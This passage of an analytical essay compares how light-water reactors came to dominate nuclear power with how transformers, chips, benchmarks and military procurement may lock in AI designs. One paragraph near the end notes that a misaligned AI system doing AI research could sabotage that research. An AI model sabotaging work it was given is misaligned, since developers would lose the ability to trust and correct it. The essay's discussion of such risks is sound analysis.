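Confidence in light water did grow with each order. A utility choosing it could point to dozens of others that had done the same, and no rival design offered that reassurance. This is closer to Cowan's bandit model, where people stop trying an uncertain option, than to a simple story of falling costs. Regulation later added another barrier. John Lindberg points out in Nuclear Engineering International that regulators refined their rules as light water became dominant, so a different design may have to be licensed under rules that do not fit it.

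### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan's history of how light water got ahead is well supported. His description of the technology as inferior has weaker support, and he acknowledges that the evidence is not conclusive.

The early cost estimates contradict one another. Figures from 1955 that J. A. Lane, one of Cowan's sources, analysed put electricity from a gas-graphite reactor at 4.7 mills per kilowatt-hour and electricity from light water at 14.7, more than three times as much. But the light-water figures assumed fairly small plants, which probably made them look worse. Studies by industrial groups between 1951 and 1953 had given almost the opposite impression:

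| Design | Estimated cost, mills per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Boiling water (light water) | 6.4 |
| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
| Pressurised water (light water) | 6.8 |
| Sodium-cooled graphite | 10.3 |

Theodore Stern, who summarised those studies in 1954, warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 mills might fall within the margin of uncertainty. Cowan's summary of them includes no figure for gas-graphite or heavy water, which became light water's main competitors. Estimates for light water ranged from 6.4 to 14.7 mills within a few years, so a utility could have justified almost any choice.

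Operating records are better evidence because they come from real plants. A plant's load factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all the time. According to Cowan, the average load factors up to 1987 were 63 percent for light water, 63 percent for gas-graphite and 73 percent for heavy water. At those rates, a heavy-water plant would produce about 16 percent more electricity than a light-water plant of the same size. But the figures do not allow for differences in regulation between countries. If each country counts equally, light water does much better, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but still trails heavy water.

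American light-water plants later raised their load factors above 90 percent, and Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* argues that this justifies much of the early optimism about the technology. It may, but the improvement came after decades of experience with hundreds of reactors. Other designs might have improved as much with as much use, so we cannot tell from the later record which design had more potential in 1960.

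Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were a disaster to build but worked well once finished, so their early record was misleading. Britain chose the design in 1965, and its first station, Dungeness B, did not supply electricity until 1983. That delay looked like clear evidence against gas cooling, but Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s the type appeared more reliable than any other.

The most direct evidence in favour of light water comes from the AEC's demonstration programme, which helped utilities build plants of several types:

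| Plant | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden | Boiling water | Ran well from 1960 |
| Yankee Rowe | Pressurised water | Finished 23 percent under budget; ran well from 1961 |
| Hallam | Sodium-cooled graphite | Equipment failures; the AEC dropped the design in 1964 |
| Piqua | Cooled by an oil-like liquid | Carbon deposits obstructed control rods and fuel |
| Fermi 1 | Sodium-cooled fast breeder | Partial meltdown in 1966 |
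| Carolinas-Virginia | Heavy water | Delays and operating problems |
| Pathfinder | Boiling water with extra-hot steam | Never entered commercial operation |
| Peach Bottom | Helium-cooled graphite | Entered service only in 1967 |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the alternatives failed in the United States mainly because light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable type in these trials. Touran likewise says the fundamental reason for light water's success was the stable performance of plants such as Yankee Rowe and Dresden.

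These results are strong evidence against the view that the market ignored a design that was ready to compete, but weaker evidence about what the alternatives could have become. Yankee Rowe drew on years of naval work on materials, pumps and fuel, while the designers of Hallam and Piqua were finding the faults in their technologies for the first time. Pathfinder's failure fits this explanation, since it used ordinary water but ran part of its core at temperatures where nobody had much experience. Touran also writes that the teams behind most of the cancelled projects thought they needed another five to ten years of development, and that engineers have proved very few reactor concepts hopeless.

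Gas cooling got a late trial at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. By the time the plant entered service, utilities were already ordering light-water reactors in large numbers. In 1956 Congress had directed the AEC to build another gas-cooled plant, outside the demonstration programme, partly so that the country would not depend entirely on pressurised water. The AEC hired two firms that had no experience with such reactors. Costs soared, and the AEC cancelled the project in 1966, just before workers were due to load the fuel.

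Experience abroad gives only limited evidence of whether light water won on its merits. Canada stayed with heavy water and made it work, which counts against the idea that light water was the only practical choice. France gave up gas-graphite for light water, but only after American subsidies and orders had changed the market. The Soviet Union also chose pressurised water for its first standard power reactor, though it had no reason to follow Westinghouse's sales campaign. That suggests the design had real advantages, although Soviet engineers had also built it for submarines first.

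### Did safety lose?

Several writers go further and argue that the early choice of light water left the world with more dangerous reactors. The 2012 paper *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) suggests that molten salt reactors could be cheaper and far less likely to fail catastrophically, and blames their neglect on an industry and a regulator that had settled on light water.

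Cowan counts two technical points against light-water reactors. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat, at first around 6 or 7 percent of the full-power amount, and the fuel can melt if it isn't cooled. The graphite in a gas-cooled reactor can absorb a lot of heat, so its temperature rises slowly and the operators have more time to respond if cooling fails. Pressurised-water reactors also depend on a large steel vessel that must hold water at very high pressure without breaking.

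Light-water reactors have a safety advantage of their own. Their water is both coolant and moderator, so losing it also stops the chain reaction. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, in the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, was not a light-water design. It used water as its coolant but graphite as its moderator. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing the rest, and the reaction accelerated.

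Graphite was also involved in the Windscale fire of 1957, when a British plutonium reactor burned and released radioactive material. But neither Windscale nor Chernobyl is a good test of the safety of gas-graphite power stations. The British power stations were cooled by carbon dioxide, while Windscale was cooled by air, which can feed a fire, and Chernobyl by water. Two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France are more relevant, because they happened in gas-graphite power reactors. Some of the fuel melted there in 1969 and again in 1980. The effects were far less serious than Chernobyl's, but the accidents show that fuel could still melt in a gas-cooled reactor.

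Light-water reactors have had serious accidents too. An accident at a small US Army boiling-water reactor killed three men in 1961. A pressurised-water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, and three boiling-water reactors melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 after a tsunami cut off power to their cooling systems. But most of the world's nuclear power experience is with light-water reactors, so they would probably have had more accidents than other types even if they were equally safe. There have been too few serious accidents, in plants that varied too much in age and design, to rank the types by safety with much confidence.

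The history of molten salt also complicates the claim that light water shut it out. Oak Ridge ran a small molten-salt reactor very successfully in the 1960s, but the researchers were mainly worried about fuel supply. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Energy* (2022) explains that planners expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium might run short. Weinberg wanted breeder reactors so that humanity could "burn the rocks" and still live well. New uranium discoveries later made the problem much less urgent.

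The molten salt project lost out directly to a sodium-cooled breeder, not to light water. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, cut molten salt and several other designs to concentrate on the breeder. It never reached the market either, and the government cancelled its planned demonstration plant in the early 1980s. Shaw was a protégé of Rickover, so the Navy still had some influence. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, by a former employee of the Los Alamos laboratory, blames Shaw's decisions for lasting harm to safety. But here the government backed the wrong alternative, which could have happened without increasing returns in the market.

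Weinberg himself came to believe that nuclear power needed safer reactors, and he and Irving Spiewak argued for them in a 1984 Science article, *Inherently Safe Reactors and a Second Nuclear Era*. An inherently safe reactor would prevent a meltdown through physical effects such as gravity and natural circulation, and would depend much less on pumps, valves and quick decisions by operators. One leading proposal at the time, Sweden's PIUS, was itself a pressurised-water reactor. It would sit in a pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. If the pumps failed, the pool water would flow into the core, stop the reaction and carry away the heat.

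PIUS never reached the market, but it suggests that engineers could have made reactors much safer by changing the rest of the design while keeping light water as the coolant and moderator. The rush to build larger reactors in the 1960s may have done more damage than the choice of light water. The heat that remains after shutdown rises with a reactor's output, so the average reactor on order in 1968 would have had to remove more than four times as much of it as the largest reactor with a year's operating experience. A slower industry could have learned more from each size before building the next.

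Buyers also had less reason to pay for safety because they would not bear the full cost of an accident. General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a plant's owner could owe and left the federal government to cover damage above the cap. Even the lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues report for the value of this protection, about $14 billion up to 2005 in 2010 prices, exceeded the AEC's known spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. The cap reduced the reward for choosing a safer design, though it did not directly favour light water because it applied to every type of reactor.

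The evidence gives good reason to think that utilities underinvested in safety, but much weaker reason to think that a clearly safer type of reactor was available but not adopted. Di Nucci attributes light water's success to several factors, giving military research a central place alongside government support, the strength of the manufacturers and conditions in export markets.

### The alternatives today

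Heavy-water reactors still supply about half of Ontario's electricity. Russia runs two large sodium-cooled fast reactors. China began commercially operating a helium-cooled graphite plant at Shidao Bay in December 2023, and its small experimental molten-salt reactor reached full power the following year. In November 2025 Chinese researchers announced that the molten-salt reactor had converted thorium, which is more plentiful than uranium, into uranium fuel. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, began site work in 2024 for a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming.

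*The Reactor Around the Corner* (Lewis, Sibley and colleagues, 2025) reports that funding for new reactor designs has increased sharply. Developers promise lower accident risks, often by using gravity and pressure differences to cool the reactor without outside power. Each design needs to be checked separately because their hazards differ. Molten salt does not need the high pressure of a water reactor, but it spreads radioactive fuel through pipes and pumps. Sodium also works at low pressure, but it burns in air and reacts with water. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* examines the safety of fast, gas-cooled and molten-salt reactors separately, and its title is a fair warning against treating all non-light-water reactors as a single, safer alternative.

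Nuclear Engineering International notes that neither governments nor utilities responded to the accidents by moving away from light water reactors. It expects a loss of confidence in the design to end nuclear construction altogether before it helps a rival. The Chinese projects may offer better evidence about the lost alternatives. If gas-cooled or molten-salt plants become cheap and reliable after only a few more are built, it will be much more plausible that they could have competed in the 1960s. Their safety will take longer to judge, because even a fairly dangerous type of reactor can run for decades without a serious accident.

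## What makes an AI design hard to displace

Light-water reactors kept their lead with the help of naval pumps and welding methods, experienced manufacturers, and utilities reassured by one another's orders. AI likewise has chips, software, research skills, tests and training data that suit the designs already in use. Some of these favor the transformer in particular, but others would help almost any neural network, so they do little to stop a safer one from replacing the transformer.

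### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than other ideas. Unsuitable hardware held deep learning back for decades. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the methods it needed, including backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. But a neural network needs enormous numbers of simple multiplications, most of which can be done at the same time. Ordinary processors handled one instruction after another and kept having to fetch data from memory, which made training a network with many layers impractical.

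Graphics processors (GPUs), originally developed for video games, do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Most earlier machines built specially for AI were designed for a different approach. The Connection Machine of 1985, for example, was better suited to programs that follow logical rules. Its maker went bankrupt after money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out. Some promising chips for neural networks appeared in the 1990s, but they had no consumer market to pay for improved versions.

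Chip makers now design for deep learning, which can put other approaches at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to be better at recognising objects from different angles and tracking how parts form a whole. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which manufacturers had optimised for multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers). Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have worked well on chips that suited them. This makes the hardware lottery hard to use as an argument about any particular design, because the same lack of hardware that may have held the design back also prevents a fair test.

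### Chips for transformers only

Designing a chip costs about the same however many people use it, which gives a popular architecture a large advantage. Etched, a start-up that announced a transformer-only chip called Sohu in 2024, put the cost of such a project at $50–100 million. If a company spends $10 billion running transformers, a chip that cuts the bill by 1 percent saves $100 million and pays for itself. If the customers of a rival architecture spend only $100 million in total, a chip designed for it would have to cut their bill by at least half to break even.

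Specialising can save far more than 1 percent. Etched calculated that only 3.3 percent of the transistors on Nvidia's H100 GPU multiply matrices, while most of the chip's area goes towards letting it run many kinds of program. Etched expected eight of its Sohu chips to do the work of 160 H100s. A rival architecture would then have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu, and Etched cited the hardware lottery as a reason to expect transformers to win. The company admitted that its chips would be useless if another architecture took over, so it was betting on a lock-in that the chips themselves would have helped to cause.

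That twentyfold advantage was a start-up's estimate for a chip it had not yet shipped. Sohu was also meant only for running finished models, so it would not have made rival designs more expensive to train. *Partnering with Etched*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes Etched's move since then from single chips to clusters of connected machines. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) reports $1 billion of demand for its first full system, and its *Accelerating Inference* (2026) values the company at $10.3 billion. These figures show strong demand for hardware that specialises in running finished models, but not necessarily for hardware that can run only transformers.

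Extropic is a clearer case of demand pulling hardware towards the leading design. It makes chips whose basic units take random values with adjustable odds. The company still expects such hardware to lead to a new kind of model, but it has adapted its plans because transformers account for so much of the demand for computing. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces a family of "transformer-like" models for its chip and reports that they use less than a hundredth of the energy GPUs need.

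Specialisation could also become less of an obstacle. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the weights of a single model directly into a chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that each new model needs a new chip, but Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers and can have the design ready for manufacture in about two months. Hooker gave a figure of two to three years for an ordinary new chip. If the Taalas method also works for unfamiliar architectures, specialised chips might delay a rival design by months instead of years. The method also has a safety drawback, because a developer who finds a serious fault in the model may have to replace the hardware.

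AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, completed its purchase of the inference chip start-up Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion (Park, 2026, *AMD Completes Taalas Acquisition*). Yet AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can support new models as they appear (Kwon, 2026, *AMD Acquires Inference Chip Start-up Taalas*). If she is right, new architectures will still have hardware to run on.

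Researchers can influence chips too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for hardware before it is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. Hooker describes a similar case, in which researchers removed many of the connections from neural networks. Existing chips could not take much advantage of this, so manufacturers began designing chips that could. But plenty of customers wanted that technique because it makes ordinary neural networks cheaper. Hooker notes that a new chip makes commercial sense only if it will be used for more than three years, and nobody can count on that for a safer design with no customers.

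### Software and know-how

Programming tools once helped hold back deep learning. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Today the main toolkits, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are built for neural networks, and Etched pointed out in 2024 that every popular library for running language models contained code optimised for transformers. The lack of tools for other designs is probably the easiest barrier to overcome. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes how AI agents can already plan, write and test software over many steps, so a small team with a new architecture no longer needs years of volunteer work to get decent tools.

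Know-how is harder to copy. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the intuitions that researchers have built up about how to get neural networks to work, which people trying other methods lack. This makes it hard to tell why a design won. Transformers overtook convolutional networks, an older type that looks for local patterns in images. But when researchers gave a convolutional network some of the engineering improvements that came with transformers, it became competitive again on large image datasets. The older design had been weaker partly because engineers had neglected it. It also caught up quickly, which suggests that switching between two designs that share chips and software can be fairly easy.

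Some ideas go unused even when they are almost free to try. A standard artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a function f:

output = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ)

In a biological neuron, the branches that receive signals transform each input before the cell adds them up:

output = f(Σ wᵢgᵢ(xᵢ))

Fishman and Hancox-Li say that this change would often take a single line of code, but that it has never caught on because researchers are not interested in copying the brain. Some ideas are neglected for reasons other than chips and software, and cheaper experiments will not help those ideas much if nobody wants to run them.

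Experience with a design matters most when a single attempt is very expensive. Developers have trained transformers at many sizes and can predict fairly well how much a larger one will improve. They would need to take the same measurements at many sizes for a new architecture before it made sense to risk a billion dollars on it. Etched expected this caution to grow as the cost of a training run rose from $1 billion towards $100 billion. Utilities in the late 1960s had a similar reason to choose light-water reactors.

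Safety research also adds to the leader's advantage. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind concentrates on measures that developers could quickly add to current systems, because it thinks very powerful AI could arrive by 2030. It leaves out slower, more fundamental work and accepts that many of its plans would not suit a different paradigm. That is a reasonable choice for a company that may need safeguards soon. But a developer that moved to a design that might need less monitoring would also lose every monitoring tool that works only on today's systems.

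### Benchmarks and inherited data

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, describe how benchmarks and leading designs can reinforce each other. A design that scores well attracts money and researchers, who improve it, so it scores better next time. Developers also learn from the mistakes of earlier models on the same test, an advantage that a new design lacks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li mention proposals to adjust scores for computing power and tuning effort, but point out that even these adjustments would not correct for the far greater number of hours that people have spent improving neural networks.

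Benchmarks protect the transformer less than this suggests. A right answer on a mathematics test earns the same credit whatever kind of system produced it, so a new architecture can win by answering more questions. Such tests do entrench the practice of judging systems only by their results. Benchmark designers could change that, and some have begun to include other qualities. HELM, a benchmark for language models, reports several measures side by side and includes a test of how well models detect toxic language.

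Developers also train new models to imitate a strong older model's answers or records of its work as an agent. The K2-Horizon models, for example, learned partly from records of agents at work. This practice makes an architecture easier to replace, because the records are mostly text and any architecture that handles text can learn from them. But it makes the way models are used harder to change, because a model trained on thousands of long, unattended tasks will be good at such tasks whatever its architecture. A design that needs a different kind of data, such as labels for the concepts its internal parts should represent, would benefit much less from these records.

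### One architecture for everything

Researchers on images, speech and language used to need different methods, but now they mostly use transformers. Fishman and Hancox-Li call this unification. They accept that it has benefits, since researchers can read one another's papers and borrow one another's techniques. Unification probably helps safety research too, because a tool for examining one transformer has a fair chance of working on another.

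They are less convinced by the comparison with physics, where a unified theory can show that apparently separate things have the same cause. A single network that handles many tasks might use the same internal mechanisms for all of them, or it might contain many separate ones. If the mechanisms are shared, learning how the network compares two quantities in one task would help explain its behaviour in others. If they are separate, researchers would have to study each task from scratch. In either case, combining text, images and other data in one network tends to make it more opaque, because nobody fully understands how the network puts them together.

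Unification also removes a useful check. Scientists are more confident in a result when several different methods agree on it, even if they are unsure which methods to trust. They lose some of that confidence when every available method is a neural network of the same type.

Fishman and Hancox-Li worry mainly that researchers will explore too little. Every improvement to the leading method makes the next one easier, while an untried method stays as hard to develop as before. Someone who wants to build an image classifier on different principles takes the usual risk that the idea won't work, and also lacks the tools, experience and colleagues that neural-network researchers already have.

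*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases a forecast on similar observations. It claims that today's paradigm has a large first-mover advantage. Its evidence includes an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced systems grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, with the money going into equipment suited to current methods. It also claims that companies will have less reason to invest in alternatives if the current paradigm keeps delivering progress, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise.

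The fifth and sixth claims are connected. If companies have little reason to invest in alternatives, few will mature, even good ones. So the lack of a mature rival supports DeepMind's prediction that the paradigm will last, but it is weak evidence that the paradigm should last. DeepMind does not claim otherwise, and notes that history contains many paradigm shifts.

DeepMind's own counterargument is that rising costs reward cheaper alternatives. Halving the cost of a $100 million training run saves $50 million, while halving the cost of a $10 billion run saves $5 billion. This is a good reason to expect companies to look for new designs eventually, but it only helps designs that are cheaper. A design that is easier to understand but costs 10 percent more becomes harder to justify as costs grow.

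### How new designs still get in

Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as facts and rules that people write down, once had nearly every advantage that neural networks have now. Most mainstream AI research used it from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. It had its own programming languages, which students had to learn, and companies built special machines for it. Neural networks still displaced it, but winning wide acceptance took them about three decades and some luck, because chips made for video games happened to suit them. Later switches were much faster. Transformers could take over research on language and then images within a few years because they ran on the same chips as the networks they replaced and used much of the same software.

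A new architecture can also replace an old one gradually. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Mamba, a newer type of network, instead updates a fixed-size summary as it processes the text, so doubling the length only doubles the work. Some companies now make hybrids that use standard attention in only some layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 family, released in 2025, includes models with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from the same year, replaces standard attention in three-quarters of its layers with a method that needs less computation. Developers can build these hybrids with most of the training data, software and chips they already use.

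*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised hardware may lead the field to neglect text diffusion. This method starts with masked or scrambled text and improves all of it over several steps, instead of writing one token at a time. But many text-diffusion models use a transformer to make those improvements, and existing chips suit transformers, so these models should be easier to adopt than capsule networks were.

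Investors will pay for unusual ideas. AMD bought World Labs, which develops models for understanding three-dimensional space, for about $8.2 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover*. The deal is good evidence of demand for AI that does something new, but not of demand for a new architecture, because a company can train a transformer on spatial data. Etched, Taalas and Extropic mostly promise to run models faster or with less energy. A safer design could benefit from the same market openings, but it would probably also have to be cheaper or more capable.

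### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems increasingly help develop their successors. This could make a neglected design cheaper to try or let the leading design pull further ahead, depending largely on who gets the help.

Suppose a safer design needs 20 times as much computation as the leading one for the same performance. DeepMind cites an estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or 1.5 times a year. Let the safer design improve a little faster, halving its needs twice a year, because researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. Closing a twentyfold gap takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, more halvings than the leader makes. If AI can double the speed of research, the results are:

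| Research that AI speeds up | Time for the safer design to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 years |
| Both designs | 4.3 years |
| Only the safer design | 1.7 years |
| Only the leading design | Never; the gap doubles every year |

There are good reasons to expect the leading design to get more of the research help. The companies with the best AI researchers, human or artificial, also sell the leading designs. Their systems have learned from a research literature that is mostly about neural networks, and improvements to an existing product are easy to measure. DeepMind expects AI systems to do similar kinds of research to people for the foreseeable future, so they may also repeat people's priorities. But a company could direct thousands of agents to a neglected design without having to persuade thousands of scientists to risk their careers on it. The barrier would then be whether the company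 was willing to pay for the computing.

METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders know little about which kinds of research benefited. But the estimate is still evidence that a leading company is already speeding up. It also strengthens DeepMind's fifth claim, because a paradigm that is improving faster gives companies even less reason to look for alternatives.

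A safer design may not have much time to catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The forecasters who wrote it all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast is not independent support for the idea that progress is accelerating. Still, if they are even roughly right, a safer design that needs four years to catch up will arrive too late to be the design that takes over AI research.

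Lock-in could be temporary and still matter a lot. Very capable AI researchers might make it easy to switch to almost any design, but they would themselves be built within today's paradigm. DeepMind notes that a misaligned system, one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, could sabotage the research it does. Such a system would be a poor choice to build its own safer replacement. If the systems are trustworthy, the early choice of design may do little lasting harm. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for people who expect both rapid progress and serious problems with the first systems that can do AI research alone.

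### Which level is hardest to change?

Lock-in looks weakest at the level of architecture. Hybrids are already in use, developers can replace a network a few layers at a time, and a successor can learn from data that transformers produced. A safer network that relies mostly on matrix multiplication mainly has to overcome a shortage of engineering experience. But one that needs unusual operations may also need its own chips, in which case the hardware lottery is a serious obstacle.

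The training method is much more firmly established. Benchmarks, automatically scored tasks and collections of model outputs all support training on results, and they keep their value when the architecture changes. Developers have changed how they produce the scores, but they still adjust a large network until it scores well. Part of the reason must be that this works extremely well. But no other approach has had comparable investment, so it is hard to say how dominant this one would be if others had.

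The form of use is still the easiest to change technically, but changing it is getting harder. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes software development in which agents write the plans, code and tests, then build on them in their next task. To take back more of that work, people would have to learn a system they had not written. A company that has used agents for a month could probably do this in a few weeks, while one that has used them for five years might have nobody left who could.

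## What armed forces ask for

Chips, trained staff and data accumulate around whichever design takes an early lead, so a design's early backers matter. For reactors, the main early backer was the US Navy, which needed a small core for its submarines. An armed force could play the same role in AI if it needed something that one design provides much better than others, and if the engineers who choose designs knew about that need.

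### From a military need to a design

Such a need can reach engineers in several ways. A research grant pays people to try an idea before anyone can sell it. A specification sets out what a product must do, and sometimes how. Purchases give the chosen supplier money and experience, as submarine orders did for Westinghouse. Certification, the official decision that a system is fit for use, can rule out a design if its makers cannot supply the required evidence.

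Armed forces may get less new technology when they specify the product they want than when they let companies propose ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of research competition that the US Air Force held at the same time. In conventional competitions the Air Force specified the product, while in open ones companies proposed their own ideas. Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology but did create lock-in, which an earlier version of the study attributed to winners' higher chance of winning a later award. This lock-in is to a supplier rather than a design, although a supplier that keeps winning will usually keep improving the design it knows.

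Certification could do the most for safer designs. Suppose an official wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one use in 10,000. If testing is the only evidence, the system has to get through about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure, because

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

If engineers can show from a system's design that certain failures are impossible, they need fewer trials to get it certified. Strict certification therefore gives companies a reason to build interpretable or bounded systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so this effect could spread beyond the armed forces.

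American rules do not yet put much of this pressure on AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software. The core guidance consistently covered cybersecurity and modular design, but it covered much less about controlling the training data, tracing a model's origins or deciding when to retrain it. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each project office had to work out for itself which rules applied.

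### When military money widens the options

Robin Cowan, who wrote the history of the light-water reactor, returned to military technology in *Quandaries in the economics of dual technologies and spillovers* (1995), written with Dominique Foray. A companion paper, *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning* (1995), distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. Learning from diversity, which usually happens in a technology's early years, means trying many versions to find out which are worth pursuing. Learning from standardisation usually happens once the technology is mature, and means concentrating on one version, which makes its remaining faults easier to find and understand.

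On this account, military research widens a technology's options when it pays for versions nobody else is trying, and narrows them when it concentrates money on one version before people have explored the others. The same armed force can do both. In *Discovery in the Context of Application* (1995), Foray and Emmanuelle Conesa describe how the United States, France and Britain kept working on missile engines that burn oxygen from the air after civilian space programmes had chosen rockets. When governments later became interested in aircraft that could fly into orbit, those countries could start from that research.

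The American project to build such an aircraft, the National Aerospace Plane, instead brought five competing companies into one team working on one design. Critics warned that this narrowed the range of ideas explored and would make the project hard to stop if it failed. Foray and Conesa accept the criticism but see a reason for the arrangement. Nobody had the instruments or test methods for flight at those speeds, and these are most useful when everyone shares them. They suggest sharing the measurement work while keeping separate design projects, which would also be a reasonable way to fund research on safer AI.

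Machine tools are an example of military demand narrowing a technology and hurting it commercially. American work on numerical control, in which coded instructions guide a cutting machine, began as a military venture. IEEE-USA InSight reports that dependence on military aerospace contracts distorted the technology, which let Japan take over America's lead in machine tools.

### Two precedents in AI

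The US military funded both of the main early approaches to AI. The Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. From the early 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, provided more money, most of which went to groups working on symbolic AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can learn them, but researchers did not yet have a practical way to train such networks, and work on neural networks shrank.

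The Navy's grant added an option, while DARPA's long support helped symbolic AI dominate. It is hard to say how much the funding mattered, because DARPA gave its researchers a lot of freedom, and symbolic AI's lead may have owed as much to their judgement as to any military demand. Either way, the episode fits the lock-in argument poorly. Military funding favoured the more interpretable design, since people write down its facts and rules. Decades of support also did not keep symbolic AI ahead once neural networks had suitable chips.

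DARPA later funded an explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, to develop learning systems that could explain their decisions while still performing well. Some teams changed neural networks so that they would learn features people could recognise. Others built models with a more readable structure, or fitted a simple model to an opaque one's behaviour and used the simple model as an explanation. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reports that users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved users' performance only on tasks difficult enough for help to matter, and they were more useful when the system was wrong.

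DARPA's programme produced methods and software, but it did not change which designs led the field. In 2020, while it was still running, OpenAI released GPT-3, a large transformer that was not designed to be interpretable. DARPA could pay researchers to develop explanation methods, but it could not make companies use them, and its grants did not commit the armed forces to buying the results. If the Pentagon had refused to buy systems without explanations for their outputs, companies would have had a stronger reason to use the methods, though perhaps also a reason to sell to other customers instead.

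### The 2026 strategy memorandum

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race and tells officials that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

The memorandum does not define alignment. Most readers will take it to concern a system's objectives, as AI researchers do, but in a document about removing bureaucratic obstacles it could also mean agreement between government offices. The rest of the text leaves less doubt about the priorities. It has these requirements for the models that the Department buys:

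- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion".
- Models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Officials had 90 days to set up benchmarks for objectivity, also as a primary criterion.
- Models must be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.
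- Systems must be modular, with documentation good enough for another company to replace a component without the main contractor's help.

None of these requirements specifies an architecture, a training method, or a model that people can understand. The word "interpretable" appears once, in a description of the results expected from a project on deterrence.

The 30-day rule still favours some designs. It rewards suppliers for delivering whatever commercial developers have just released, so a safer design that took a year to check would always be out of date. The rule also leaves little time to gather evidence. Completing 30,000 trials in 30 days means running 1,000 a day, and a substantially changed model may need a new set of trials. Early access to models would help, as would evidence that carried over from one version to the next.

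Another instruction, which resembles Arthur's model, requires the Department to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and to base future funding decisions mainly on those figures. A system that gets into use early will have better figures, and the resulting money will help it improve. This is a sensible way to stop paying for software nobody wants, but it also makes it harder for later systems to get started.

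Existing safety rules are not secure either. The memorandum requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Much of the guidance that Lugo and Davis examined is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive it.

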